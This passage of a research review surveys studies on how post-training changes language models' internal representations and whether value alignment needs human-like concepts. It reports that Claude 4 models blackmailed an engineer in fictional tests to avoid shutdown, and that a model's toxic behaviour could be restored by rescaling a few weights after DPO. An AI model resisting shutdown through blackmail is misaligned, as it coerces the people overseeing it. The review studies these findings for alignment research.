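Schiekiera and colleagues tested directly how far a model's answers reflect its internal organisation. In their forced-choice task, the model saw a noun and 16 others and picked the two most closely related. Together with a free-association task, this produced more than 17.5 million trials over 5,000 nouns. They then used RSA to compare each model's hidden states with several other maps:

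| Map compared with a model's hidden states | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of the other models' hidden states | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.11 |

A model's forced choices contain much more information about its internal structure than its free associations do, which supports the decision by Studdiford and colleagues to use a constrained question. But a correlation of 0.43 leaves much of that structure unexplained, and other models' hidden states predicted a model's hidden states better than its own answers did. The models may share much structure that their answers only partly express.

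All eight models were instruction-tuned. The most important figure for comparing models before and after tuning would be the same correlation for base models. If that correlation were much lower, a base model's answers would be a worse guide to its concepts, and some of the 0.13 would come from the test.

### Reading activations before and after tuning

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used activations to predict the human choices from THINGS. They showed Llama 3 70B a list of descriptions paired with words, followed by a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite" for "moon". They used the vector the model formed just before giving the word as its representation of the concept. Similarities between these vectors predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 43.5% for FastText.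 FastText's strong results against prompted models therefore don't mean that it represents objects more like people do than language models do.

Activations also depend on the prompt. Llama's map of the concepts had an RSA correlation with its map after 120 examples of 0.80 when the list contained one example, and 0.97 when it contained 24. Reading activations doesn't require a correctly formatted answer, but the model still has to infer what the prompt is about.

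*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) compared brain scans with models' activations before and after instruction tuning. The researchers gave 25 models the same stories and sentences that people had read or heard in a scanner. They fitted a linear regression from each model's activations to the brain responses and tested its predictions on responses left out of the fitting. Instruction tuning improved the predictions by 6.2% on average. To find out why, they trained one copy of LLaMA 7B on instructions and answers, and another on the same data with the instructions removed. Both copies improved, but the one trained with instructions improved more, so the extra text didn't fully explain the improvement.

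The same study found no general improvement in how well the models' word probabilities predicted people's reading times. Aw and colleagues call this match with reading times "behavioral alignment", although it doesn't involve preferences or good conduct. The internal measure improved and the external one didn't, which is the reverse of what better instruction-following alone would produce.

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain*, found no consistent benefit from instruction tuning when they used models' attention weights to predict the eye movements and brain activity of about 50 people reading articles. These weights determine how much each word's representation draws on earlier words. Predictions improved as models grew from 774 million to 65 billion parameters, but base and tuned models of the same size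 did equally well. However, putting an instruction, such as a request for a translation, before a sentence shifted attention within the sentence much more in tuned models than in base ones.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Aw and colleagues saw little or no gain in some of their larger models, including LLaMA models, and Gao and colleagues worked mainly with the LLaMA family. The two studies also measured different parts of the network, and attention weights could stay similar while the vectors they combine change. *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports better brain alignment after tuning in two models that process video. Both versions of each model received the instruction "Describe the video", so the tuned version may have done better because it was trained to follow instructions.

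These experiments measure how models process sentences, stories and videos, not how they arrange individual concepts such as lions, bears and guitars. A closer test would present each of the 128 concepts to the base and tuned versions in identical sentences without instructions, then compare how well each version's activations predict the human choices. Researchers could also repeat the original questions and record which of the two names the model assigns a higher probability, so that a base model would always give a usable answer. If the tuned models still matched people's choices better than the base models in both tests, the evidence that post-training changes concepts would be much stronger.

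## What preference training changes inside a model

Preference training can change a model's internal vectors as well as its answers, but that alone is weak evidence about representational alignment. The changes could be too small to matter, differ each time developers repeat the training, or be large but unrelated to the new behaviour. Researchers have therefore compared models' internals before and after training. Some have also tried to use those internals to predict how training a model on one value will affect its other values.

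Understanding what preference training changes inside a model has become more important in practice as models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. Developers who check only a model's answers and written reasoning may therefore miss more of what goes wrong.

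### How few tokens shift

Early evidence suggested that post-training changes very little. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model answer 1,000 questions, choosing its most probable token at each step. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. With Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

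The remaining tokens mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". The base model usually ranked factual words first too, such as the name "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight. Lin and colleagues also wrote a prompt with three example answers and some general instructions. With that prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or outperformed their tuned versions. The researchers concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model the manner of an assistant, while its knowledge comes from pre-training.

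The percentages make the change look smaller than it is, because the base model is always given the tuned model's answer so far. Suppose the tuned model answers a dangerous request with a 20-token refusal that begins "I cannot", and the base model would have complied. The token "cannot" counts as shifted. But given "I cannot", the base model may well continue the refusal in the same words, and 19 of the 20 tokens would then count as unshifted even though the behaviour has reversed. The shifts that Lin and colleagues found were largest near the start of answers. Their method compares only outputs, so it can't show whether the two models reach the same token in the same way.

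### Toxic directions that stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, before and after they used DPO to make it less toxic. Each of its 24 layers contains a block that adds vectors to the model's running representation of the text. If $x$ is the vector that enters the block, the block adds

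$$\sum_i g(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i,$$

where $g$ is a function that stays near zero for negative inputs. Each key vector $k_i$ determines when the block adds the matching value vector $v_i$, and how much of it. A value vector that points towards the embeddings of certain tokens makes those tokens more probable.

To find the value vectors behind toxic language, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier that recognised toxic comments from the model's last-layer vectors with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the classifier's own vector. The tokens these value vectors promoted most were largely insults and obscenities. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, subtracting one of the value vectors during generation cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which is good evidence that it contributed to the toxicity.

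DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but barely changed the toxic value vectors. All the model's parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. Instead, many small changes in earlier layers together shifted $x$ so that it matched the toxic keys less well.

In an invented example, a toxic key is $(1, 0)$ and the incoming vector is $(0.5, 1)$. Their dot product is 0.5, so the block adds some of the toxic value vector. If training moves the incoming vector to $(0.05, 1)$, the dot product falls to 0.05 and the block adds almost none of it, though neither the key nor the value vector has changed. Multiplying the key by ten would bring the dot product back to 0.5.

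To undo the training, Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of the model's roughly 98,000 keys by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before the training, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well as before. They offer this as an explanation of why people can so easily get around safety training. However, they edited the model's weights and did not test whether prompts that get past a model's refusals work by the same mechanism.

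The experiment covers one small model and one kind of behaviour. It still shows that a model can halve its toxic output while its parameters stay nearly the same, and that a model can behave better without losing the means to behave as it did before.

### Components that work against a preference

Two years later, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, measured how much each part of a larger model helps or hinders a preferred answer. In one of their tests, Llama 3 8B reads a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, and the preferred answer is the one in the passage. The score is the margin between the preferred answer and the alternative, measured in the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. To find the effect of one component, the researchers set its output to zero and recalculate the margin:

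$$\text{effect} = \text{margin with the component} - \text{margin without it}.$$

If removing a component lowers the margin from 2.0 to 1.2, that component has an effect of $+0.8$ and supports the preferred answer. If removing another component raises the margin from 2.0 to 2.6, that one has an effect of $-0.6$ and works against the preferred answer.

On 283 of 300 questions, at least one of the model's 32 attention layers raised the margin by more than 0.5 while another lowered it by more than 0.5. A model can therefore give the preferred answer even though some of its components lower the margin. How often these opposing effects occur depends on the task and the chosen threshold. Zhang and colleagues found them on only 28 of 300 inputs when the preference was for a particular sentiment in film reviews.

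DPO changed a layer's average effect by a mean of 1.00, and eight of the 32 layers switched between helping and hindering the preferred answer. After training, 11 layers still worked against that answer on average. Lee and colleagues had earlier stressed how little the weights moved, while Zhang and colleagues found large changes in what components contribute. These findings are compatible because a component's effect depends on the vectors it receives as well as on its own weights. Both studies found that parts of the model that opposed the trained behaviour remained after training.

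Zhang and colleagues then used their measurements to change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. They trained small adjustments to the outputs of a few components, using a loss of the same form as DPO. The adjustments contain between 256 and 16,384 numbers, and developers can switch them off at any time. The table compares adjustments that act throughout an answer with those that act only while the model reads the prompt.

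| Test | Starting model | DPO | Adjusted throughout | Adjusted on the prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J: summary preferred to a human-written one | 44.4% | 62.1% | 61.7% | 52.8% |
| LION-Llama 3 8B: the same | 71.4% | 84.7% | 79.1% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3 8B: output contains the passage's answer | 59.4% | 88.9% | 81.9% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3 8B: output is exactly that answer | 3.7% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 64.7% |

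The adjustments came close to DPO on summaries, but the last two rows show that the results depend heavily on the measure used. The model adjusted throughout usually mentioned the right answer but never gave it alone. The comparison with DPO is also imprecise because the methods used different training data and different amounts of computation. Choosing components by their measured effects worked better than three random choices in both models tested on summaries and both tested on contradictory passages, though an existing selection method did better in one of these four cases.

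Direct hidden-state alignment changes a model's hidden states, which are internal vectors, so that its outputs fit a preference. Despite its name, it is behavioural rather than representational alignment, because the vectors don't have to match those of another system. The neologisms described earlier work similarly, in that a preference loss trains an embedding while the rest of the model stays frozen.

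### Comparing a change with repeat runs

Studies of this kind usually compare one base model with one trained version of it. Zhang and colleagues report a narrow uncertainty range for the average change under DPO, but that range reflects variation between questions. It doesn't measure how much the result would change if someone repeated the training with different random choices.

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to call software functions. They compared the change fine-tuning made to the base model with the differences between runs.

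To describe the model's internal state, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few items from a long list of features. A feature may correspond to something recognisable, such as numbers or blank space. Here the list had 32,768 features, of which 50 were active at a time. Chen and colleagues gave the model 500 passages of ordinary text and recorded the active features in layers 14 and 22 at the last token of each. A feature $i$ in the earlier layer and a feature $j$ in the later one then get a weight,

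$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{x} z_i(x)\,z'_j(x),$$

where $z_i(x)$ and $z'_j(x)$ are how strongly the two features are active on passage $x$. (For each passage, only the 2,000 largest products count.) The 10,000 pairs with the largest weights become the edges of a co-activation graph. An edge means that two features tend to be active together, and doesn't show that one causes the other.

The distance between two models is the share of edges they don't have in common,

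$$D = 1 - \frac{|E \cap E'|}{|E \cup E'|},$$

with $E$ and $E'$ as the two sets of edges. If one model has edges A, B, C and D and the other has A, B, C and E, they share three of five edges in total, so the distance is 0.4.

Supervised fine-tuning moved the graph 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model, replacing roughly 300 of the 10,000 edges. Runs that differed only in their random choices were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, or roughly 185 edges. Much of the change that a single comparison would attribute to fine-tuning therefore varies from run to run, but the distance from the base model was clearly larger than any distance between runs. The next table gives the same comparison for other kinds of training.

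| Training | Distance between runs | Distance from the base model | Runs further from the base than any two runs from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100 to 300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

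Every row except the first is for Qwen3-1.7B. The distances between the DPO runs and the base model are at the upper edge of the range of distances between the DPO runs themselves, and longer training did not consistently move the graph further. Chen and colleagues at first reported that the number of DPO runs outside this range rose from none to two to all four as training steps increased. They withdrew that claim because the pattern disappeared when they rebuilt all the graphs on one type of graphics processor. They had originally built the base model's graph on a different type from most of the others.

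At 29 steps, every SFT run had moved further from the base model than every DPO run. But the DPO runs used a tenth of the learning rate, so this doesn't show that preference pairs change a model less than example answers do.

Four reruns also can't provide strong statistical evidence, however large the gap. If the base model were just another draw from the process that produced the four trained models, each of the five would be equally likely to be the odd one out, so the base model would have up to a one-in-five chance of standing apart like this. Chen and colleagues later did 20 fine-tuning runs, all of which fell outside the range, and this lowers that upper limit to one in 21. The calculation is a convention more than a description of the training, since every run starts from the base model.

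### Why a non-detection is not evidence of no change

The GRPO runs were no further from the base model than from one another. The comparison can miss a change that every run shares, so it doesn't establish that GRPO left the model's internal organisation unchanged.

Suppose a base model's graph has 100 edges, and each training run removes ten and adds ten. Five of the removals and five of the additions are the same in every run, and the rest differ between runs. Each run then shares 90 edges with the base model. Any two runs also share 90 edges, made up of 85 original edges and five new ones. Every pair of graphs is therefore 0.18 apart, so the distances don't distinguish the base model from the runs, even though half of each run's changes are common to all of them.

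The published distances for GRPO fit this pattern. By the same arithmetic, two GRPO runs share about half of their edge changes, while two SFT runs share about 70%. Some of the overlap is probably uninformative, because almost any disturbance could push out an edge that barely made the top 10,000. The figures are still easily consistent with a real effect that the test can't separate from noise.

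GRPO also improved the model's accuracy at calling functions on 100 new problems, so it had changed something inside the model. The graph was built from ordinary text, where a change specific to function calls might not appear. Chen and colleagues tried building graphs from function-calling prompts instead, but those graphs couldn't detect even the effect of SFT. To show that a change is negligible, researchers would have to set a threshold in advance and then show that the change falls below it, and nobody did this for GRPO.

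Of the edges that SFT removed and GRPO kept, those leading to a single feature accounted for 63% of the lost weight. That feature is active on most tokens and relates to numbers, blank space and markup, so the model may have learned to give less weight to boilerplate. When Chen and colleagues disturbed the features that appeared only in the fine-tuned model's graph, its output changed 12 times as much on average as when they disturbed comparable random features. But at two of three settings, the effect of these features relative to those found only in the base model's graph was smaller in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. A new mechanism would predict the opposite. The researchers therefore claim that fine-tuning changed which features are active together, but not that it changed how the model computes its answers.

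The DPO and GRPO runs were also brief. In the much longer training of Tülu 3, the model family described earlier, SFT moved the graph by 0.331 from the base model, DPO moved it by a further 0.204, and the final stage of reinforcement learning moved it by 0.042 or 0.094, depending on the algorithm. There is only one model per stage, so we don't know how closely a second run would reproduce these distances. Still, they suggest that the small distances for DPO in the table are not typical of DPO at full scale.

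### Predicting how a trained value spreads

The studies described so far start with a trained model and look for what changed. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, asked whether a model's representations before training could predict the effects of training. For example, training a model to be more honest may also make it more or less considerate, and developers would like to know which before they begin.

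The researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 49 of them, they found enough public preference data to assemble 4,000 pairs of answers in which one answer clearly fitted the value better. They used DPO to train a separate copy of a model on each value, and also trained copies by SFT on synthetic examples. They did this with four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families, giving eight combinations of model and method.

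To measure the effects, they wrote 11,188 scenarios in which a model has to choose between two actions, each favoured by a different value. Let $a$ be a model's score on some value before training, from 0 to 1, and $a'$ its score after training on another value. The spread from the trained value $v_1$ to the measured value $v_2$ is

$$G(v_1,v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a,\\[8pt] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a.\end{cases}$$

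If training on honesty raises a model's score on considerateness from 0.40 to 0.55, the spread is $0.15/0.60 = 0.25$, so training has closed a quarter of the gap between the original score and 1. If the score falls to 0.30, the spread is $-0.10/0.40 = -0.25$. Computing the spread for every pair gives a table of 49 trained values by 66 measured ones.

Liu and colleagues then looked for a cheaper way to predict the table. The simplest is to compare written descriptions of the values, using a network that turns sentences into vectors. A second method gives the model answers that support a value and answers that oppose it, averages the model's activations for each group, and subtracts:

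$$p_v = \bar h_{\text{supporting}} - \bar h_{\text{opposing}}.$$

The result, called a persona vector, is the direction in which the model's activations move when the model acts on the value. Another method uses the direction in which DPO would push the activations. Under both methods, training on one value is predicted to spread most to the values whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to that value's vector.

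The best methods based on activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured spread, compared with 0.05 for written descriptions. How similar two values sound is therefore a poor guide to how much changing one will change the other.

Even a very good method of this kind couldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions and the effects of training may not be. For example, training on honesty might raise considerateness by 0.3 while training on considerateness raises honesty by only 0.1. Liu and colleagues put the ceiling for symmetric measures at 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 is about half of that and accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks, so a developer could use the method to decide which side effects to check first but not to rule any out.

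The difference between 0.05 and 0.45 comes partly from using examples of behaviour instead of descriptions and partly from access to the model's internals. When the researchers ran the same sentence network on supporting and opposing answers, its predictions were much better than with descriptions, but still worse than those based on activations.

The similarities between values were also much the same across models. Liu and colleagues compared the 66 persona vectors across the eight combinations using representational similarity analysis, the pairwise method described earlier. The correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 and averaged 0.84. The average is the same without the four comparisons between versions of the same base model.

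The study uses both meanings of alignment. Training each copy on a value is behavioural alignment, and the scenario scores measure how far it succeeded. The 0.84 figure measures representational alignment between the models. The 0.45 figure connects the two kinds of alignment by comparing how values are arranged inside a model with how training changes that model's behaviour.

The word "alignment" in the paper's title refers only to aligning behaviour. The models' agreement with one another doesn't show that people would arrange the values in the same way. Because the researchers calculated the vectors before training on the values, the 0.45 shows that a model's existing representations help predict how its behaviour will change, but it doesn't show how training changes those representations.

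The same vectors also helped somewhat in predicting which sets of values a model would return to after being pushed away from them. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3 8B on 64 different sets of six values and called a set coherent if its persona vectors were similar on average. They then inserted text into the conversation as if the model had already begun to act against its trained values. Models trained on more coherent sets were more likely to return to their values, with a correlation of 0.43. When coherence was measured from written descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance. An organisation that writes principles for a model could use such a check to find combinations the model is likely to abandon under pressure, although the study tested sets of six randomly chosen values, not a complete constitution.

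### When training carries over

Developers need training to affect situations they didn't think to include. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests when the alternative was being shut down. They first tried the most direct remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well. This reduced its rate of bad behaviour across three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data lowered it to about 1%.

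A set of examples much less similar to those tests worked just as well on them, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. In these conversations, a person describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant is never tempted. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely.

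The two kinds of data differed most in how widely their effects generalised. Training on scenarios like the tests improved test scores but did not reduce bad behaviour in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems also generalised. In one experiment it cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

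In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These results, also from Anthropic, are consistent with that statement. The direct remedy clearly generalized poorly, but better-chosen examples, such as the advice data, can avoid this problem, at least on the tests that Kutasov and colleagues used.

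Other evidence of carry-over involves more similar tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. But each method was still tested on the problem it was designed to reduce, which is easier than carrying over from advice about dilemmas to an agent's own conduct.

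None of these experiments explains the carry-over in terms of representations, and Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work. The most similar training data failed, much as written descriptions failed to predict how values spread. In both cases, surface similarity was a poor guide. If persona vectors could predict that the advice data would have the wider effect, they would be useful to developers well beyond the 66 values tested so far.

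In one of Anthropic's tests, models that had learned about the constitution from documents gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which Kutasov and colleagues take as a sign that the model still doesn't fully identify with the character it was trained to have.

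## Whether learning human values requires human-like concepts

A system has to learn people's values before it can act on them. Developers usually have it infer those values from choices, ratings and examples. Some researchers argue that this inference fails unless the system also understands the concepts behind people's choices. If they are right, value alignment requires some form of representational alignment first. Others point out that two systems can behave identically even if their internal workings are completely different.

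### The wrong explanation for a choice

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that what a person values depends on the concepts they are using at the time. In one example, a person is standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes everyone knows what a bike lane is might conclude that this person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

They make the argument precise with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from a person's behaviour and looks for the reward that best explains it. If a person takes actions $a_t$ in situations $s_t$, the probability of a candidate reward $R$ is

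$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(R)\prod_t \pi_{R,T}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

$T$ describes what each action really leads to, and $\pi_{R,T}$ is the policy of someone who pursues $R$ with full knowledge of $T$. But people plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings, which Rane and colleagues call a construal. They write it as $\tilde T$ and have the observer infer it together with the reward:

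$$P(R,\tilde T \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(R,\tilde T)\prod_t \pi_{R,\tilde T}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

In their example, Alice wants coffee and can get it at a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is sometimes in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, and she may not know the building is unlocked.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two observers watch Alice on three mornings in three neighbourhoods. In the first neighbourhood, the bakery is on the street and she goes there. In the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. Someone who thinks both places are reachable chooses their favourite 95% of the time, and someone who thinks only one is reachable goes to that one. Both observers in the table start with no opinion about Alice's preference. The second also starts with no opinion about whether she knows that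 the buildings are unlocked.

| | Observer who assumes Alice knows | Observer who considers both possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of her choices if she prefers the bakery | 0.002 | 0.476 |
| Probability of her choices if she prefers fast food | 0.045 | 0.048 |
| Resulting belief that she prefers the bakery | 5% | 91% |

The first observer can explain a preference for the bakery only by supposing that Alice twice went to the wrong place by chance. The second can better explain her choices by supposing that she didn't know she could get in. In a new city, the first observer would direct her to the fast-food restaurant.

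In this example the person lacks a concept that the observer has, but the same mistake can happen when the observer is the one missing a concept. If a woman walks past two bakeries to buy bread at a third because it is the only kosher one, an observer with no concept of kosher food might conclude that she enjoys walking. It would then recommend a distant bakery in the next city too, whether or not the bread was kosher.

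Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much the mistake can cost. Consider two agents that learn from the same person, one of which takes the construal into account while the other doesn't. The difference in the total reward they earn in the real environment is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1,$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The first factor is 90 times the largest reward when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 9,900 times when it is 0.99. The formula shows how bad the error can get, not how bad it usually is.

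### How people solve the same problem

To test whether the error occurs in practice, Rane and colleagues simulated people walking through three small mazes towards a pink or a yellow goal. Some obstacles had notches that a person could walk through, but only some of the simulated people realised this. In the hardest case, a person preferred pink, didn't understand notches, and could reach pink in only one of the three mazes. An observer that inferred only the reward concluded confidently but wrongly that this person preferred yellow. An observer that inferred the reward and the construal together correctly identified the preference for pink. The two observers did about equally well when the person understood notches.

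The researchers then showed replays of the same routes to 100 people and asked them what each walker knew and preferred. In the hardest case, 70% correctly identified the preferred goal, and in the other three cases 98% or 99% did. The joint observer's conclusions about preferences correlated with people's at 0.97, compared with 0.76 for the observer that ignored construals.

Each of those correlations is based on only four cases. The instructions also told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to notches, and that a walker could think a goal was out of reach. The experiment shows that people can use this information to infer a preference, but not that they would have considered these possibilities without being told.

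The joint observer had a similar advantage, because Rane and colleagues had programmed in the one concept that might be missing. They acknowledge that real situations contain countless others. Allowing for more possible gaps in a person's knowledge also makes behaviour harder to interpret. Without evidence from the first morning, the second observer in the coffee example would put the chance that the person prefers the bakery at only 35%, because someone who sees no way into the courtyard buys fast food whatever she prefers.

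The word "prerequisite" in the title is stronger than the results support. The simpler observer failed in only one of the four cases, and Rane and colleagues conclude that value alignment without concept alignment "may often be impossible". Their successful observer represents the notches as open and also models how someone who didn't know this would act. It therefore needs a model of the person's concepts but doesn't need to share them. Similarly, a doctor can understand why a patient who believes in the four humours asks for bloodletting without sharing the belief.

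The argument also applies to preference training. If a labeller picks a program because they didn't notice a bug, the reward model may learn that people like programs with that bug. Rane and colleagues similarly argue that a recommender system shouldn't infer a taste for expensive goods from the purchases of customers who didn't know about a cheaper alternative.

### Learning values from similar cases

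Human-like representations might also help a system apply what it has learned about someone's values to new cases. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a household robot that its owner scolds for stealing candy. The robot should conclude that it shouldn't steal other things either, without trying each one. Whether it draws that conclusion depends on which actions it treats as similar.

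Their agents make this dependence explicit. An agent predicts the ratings of new actions from those of actions it has already tried:

$$\hat y = K_*^\top K^{-1} y.$$

Here $y$ holds the known ratings, $K$ the similarities among the tried actions, and $K_*$ the similarities between tried and new ones. With a single tried action, the prediction is its rating multiplied by its similarity to the new action. Suppose the agent has learned that "steal a quarter from the store keeper" rates $-40$ on a scale where 0 is neutral, and is now considering refusing to pay a taxi driver. If it rates the similarity between the two actions at 0.8, it predicts $-32$ and avoids the new one. If it rates the similarity at 0.1, it predicts $-4$ and may well try it.

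Wynn and colleagues first tested the idea in more than 2,300 simulations. They started with an agent whose similarities came directly from the simulated ratings, then corrupted those similarities by varying amounts. Agents with more accurate similarities learned in fewer steps (correlations of $-0.61$ to $-0.74$ between accuracy and number of steps) and took fewer immoral actions ($-0.70$ to $-0.80$). Agents whose similarities fell below a certain accuracy did worse than one that ignored similarity. These results are close to inevitable, because the uncorrupted similarities were derived from the same ratings the agent had to learn.

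The experiments with human data are more informative. The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, based on an existing set of examples about justice. Two hundred people rated the actions on ten scales, such as morality, honesty and fairness, with 20 people for each scale. Another 200 judged how similar pairs of actions were. The researchers also collected similarity judgments from 20 language models and gave each model's judgments to a simple learning agent that couldn't revise them.

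The agent spent 1,000 steps learning from 25 of the 50 actions. At each step it chose one of ten actions and received a noisy version of that action's average human rating. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. An action counted as bad if its rating was below 50 out of 100. The table gives correlations between how human-like a model's similarities were and how well its agent performed, for six of the ten scales.

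| Scale | Average rating while learning | Bad actions while learning | Average rating on new actions | Bad actions among new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

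Agents with more human-like similarities usually chose better among new actions. The evidence on safety during learning is mixed, since on four of the ten scales, including morality, these agents took slightly more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that they took more actions rated just below the cutoff of 50 and far fewer that people rated very low. This would still be safer overall, but a count of bad actions doesn't show the difference. The claim of faster learning rests mainly on the simulations, because the later experiments fixed the number of steps.

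Human-like similarities didn't help with difficulty, the exception among new actions. The researchers suspect that how hard an action is varies too much from person to person for a shared notion of similarity to be useful.

The 20 models' similarities correlated with people's at only 0.06 to 0.40, so none of the models was very human-like. The models also differed in many other ways that could have affected the results. Wynn and colleagues partly dealt with this by gradually moving each embedding model's similarities towards the human ones while leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. Every model's agent improved, which is better evidence that the similarities themselves were responsible.

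A control experiment gave one agent the human similarities and another agent similarities based on the number of characters in each description. When learning morality, the first took 38 bad actions in 1,000 steps and the second took 594. When the reward was the length of the description, the first took 72 and the second took 31. Human similarities help an agent learn human values because they fit that task, but they aren't better for every task.

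Similarity judgments may suit this task especially well because people's values affect them. People may regard stealing a quarter and refusing to pay a taxi driver as similar partly because both are wrong. If so, an agent given these judgments has learned something about morality before it receives its first reward. In a stricter test, researchers would first remove the part of the judgments that moral ratings can predict.

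The tasks also differ greatly from the personal assistant that motivates the study. The agents learned average ratings by English-speaking internet users in the United States, not the values of any one person. Nine language models that chose actions directly, with the earlier rewards listed in the prompt, almost never chose immoral ones. The worst model averaged 2.9 immoral actions, and most averaged less than one. That left little room for improvement, and the correlations with human-likeness were only 0.10 for reward and $-0.16$ for immoral actions. Those models included GPT-4 and Llama 3, and testing current models would require a much harder task.

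Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful for value alignment but not sufficient. They don't claim that such representations are necessary.

### Same outputs, different representations

Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude in their review that a model can produce aligned outputs without having aligned representations, and that aligning its representations doesn't guarantee aligned outputs. They illustrate the first point with sorting algorithms. To sort the list 3, 1, 2, bubblesort swaps neighbours that are out of order, which gives 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3. Quicksort might pick the 2 and put smaller numbers before it and larger ones after it, which gives the same result. The two algorithms take different steps but produce the same output for every list of numbers, so nobody could tell them apart from their outputs alone.

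The second half of the conclusion follows because an output depends on both a representation and what the system does with it. Two people might agree exactly about which films resemble each other, while one seeks out horror films and the other avoids them. A difference in two systems' outputs proves that their representations differ only if both systems process their representations in the same way.

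The same review describes the two as closely linked in practice. A system's initial representations constrain what it will learn to output, and learning to produce certain outputs changes its representations. The review therefore treats representational alignment as one possible tool for aligning behaviour, alongside more direct methods.

Even the benefit of human-like representations for learning isn't a simple matter of more being better. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, studied how well systems learn new categories from a handful of examples. In their theory, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it closer to the dog than to the chair?" If the two disagree about similarity in a share $\epsilon$ of cases, that share of the answers misleads the student. Each answer then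 carries

$$C = 1 + \epsilon\log_2\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

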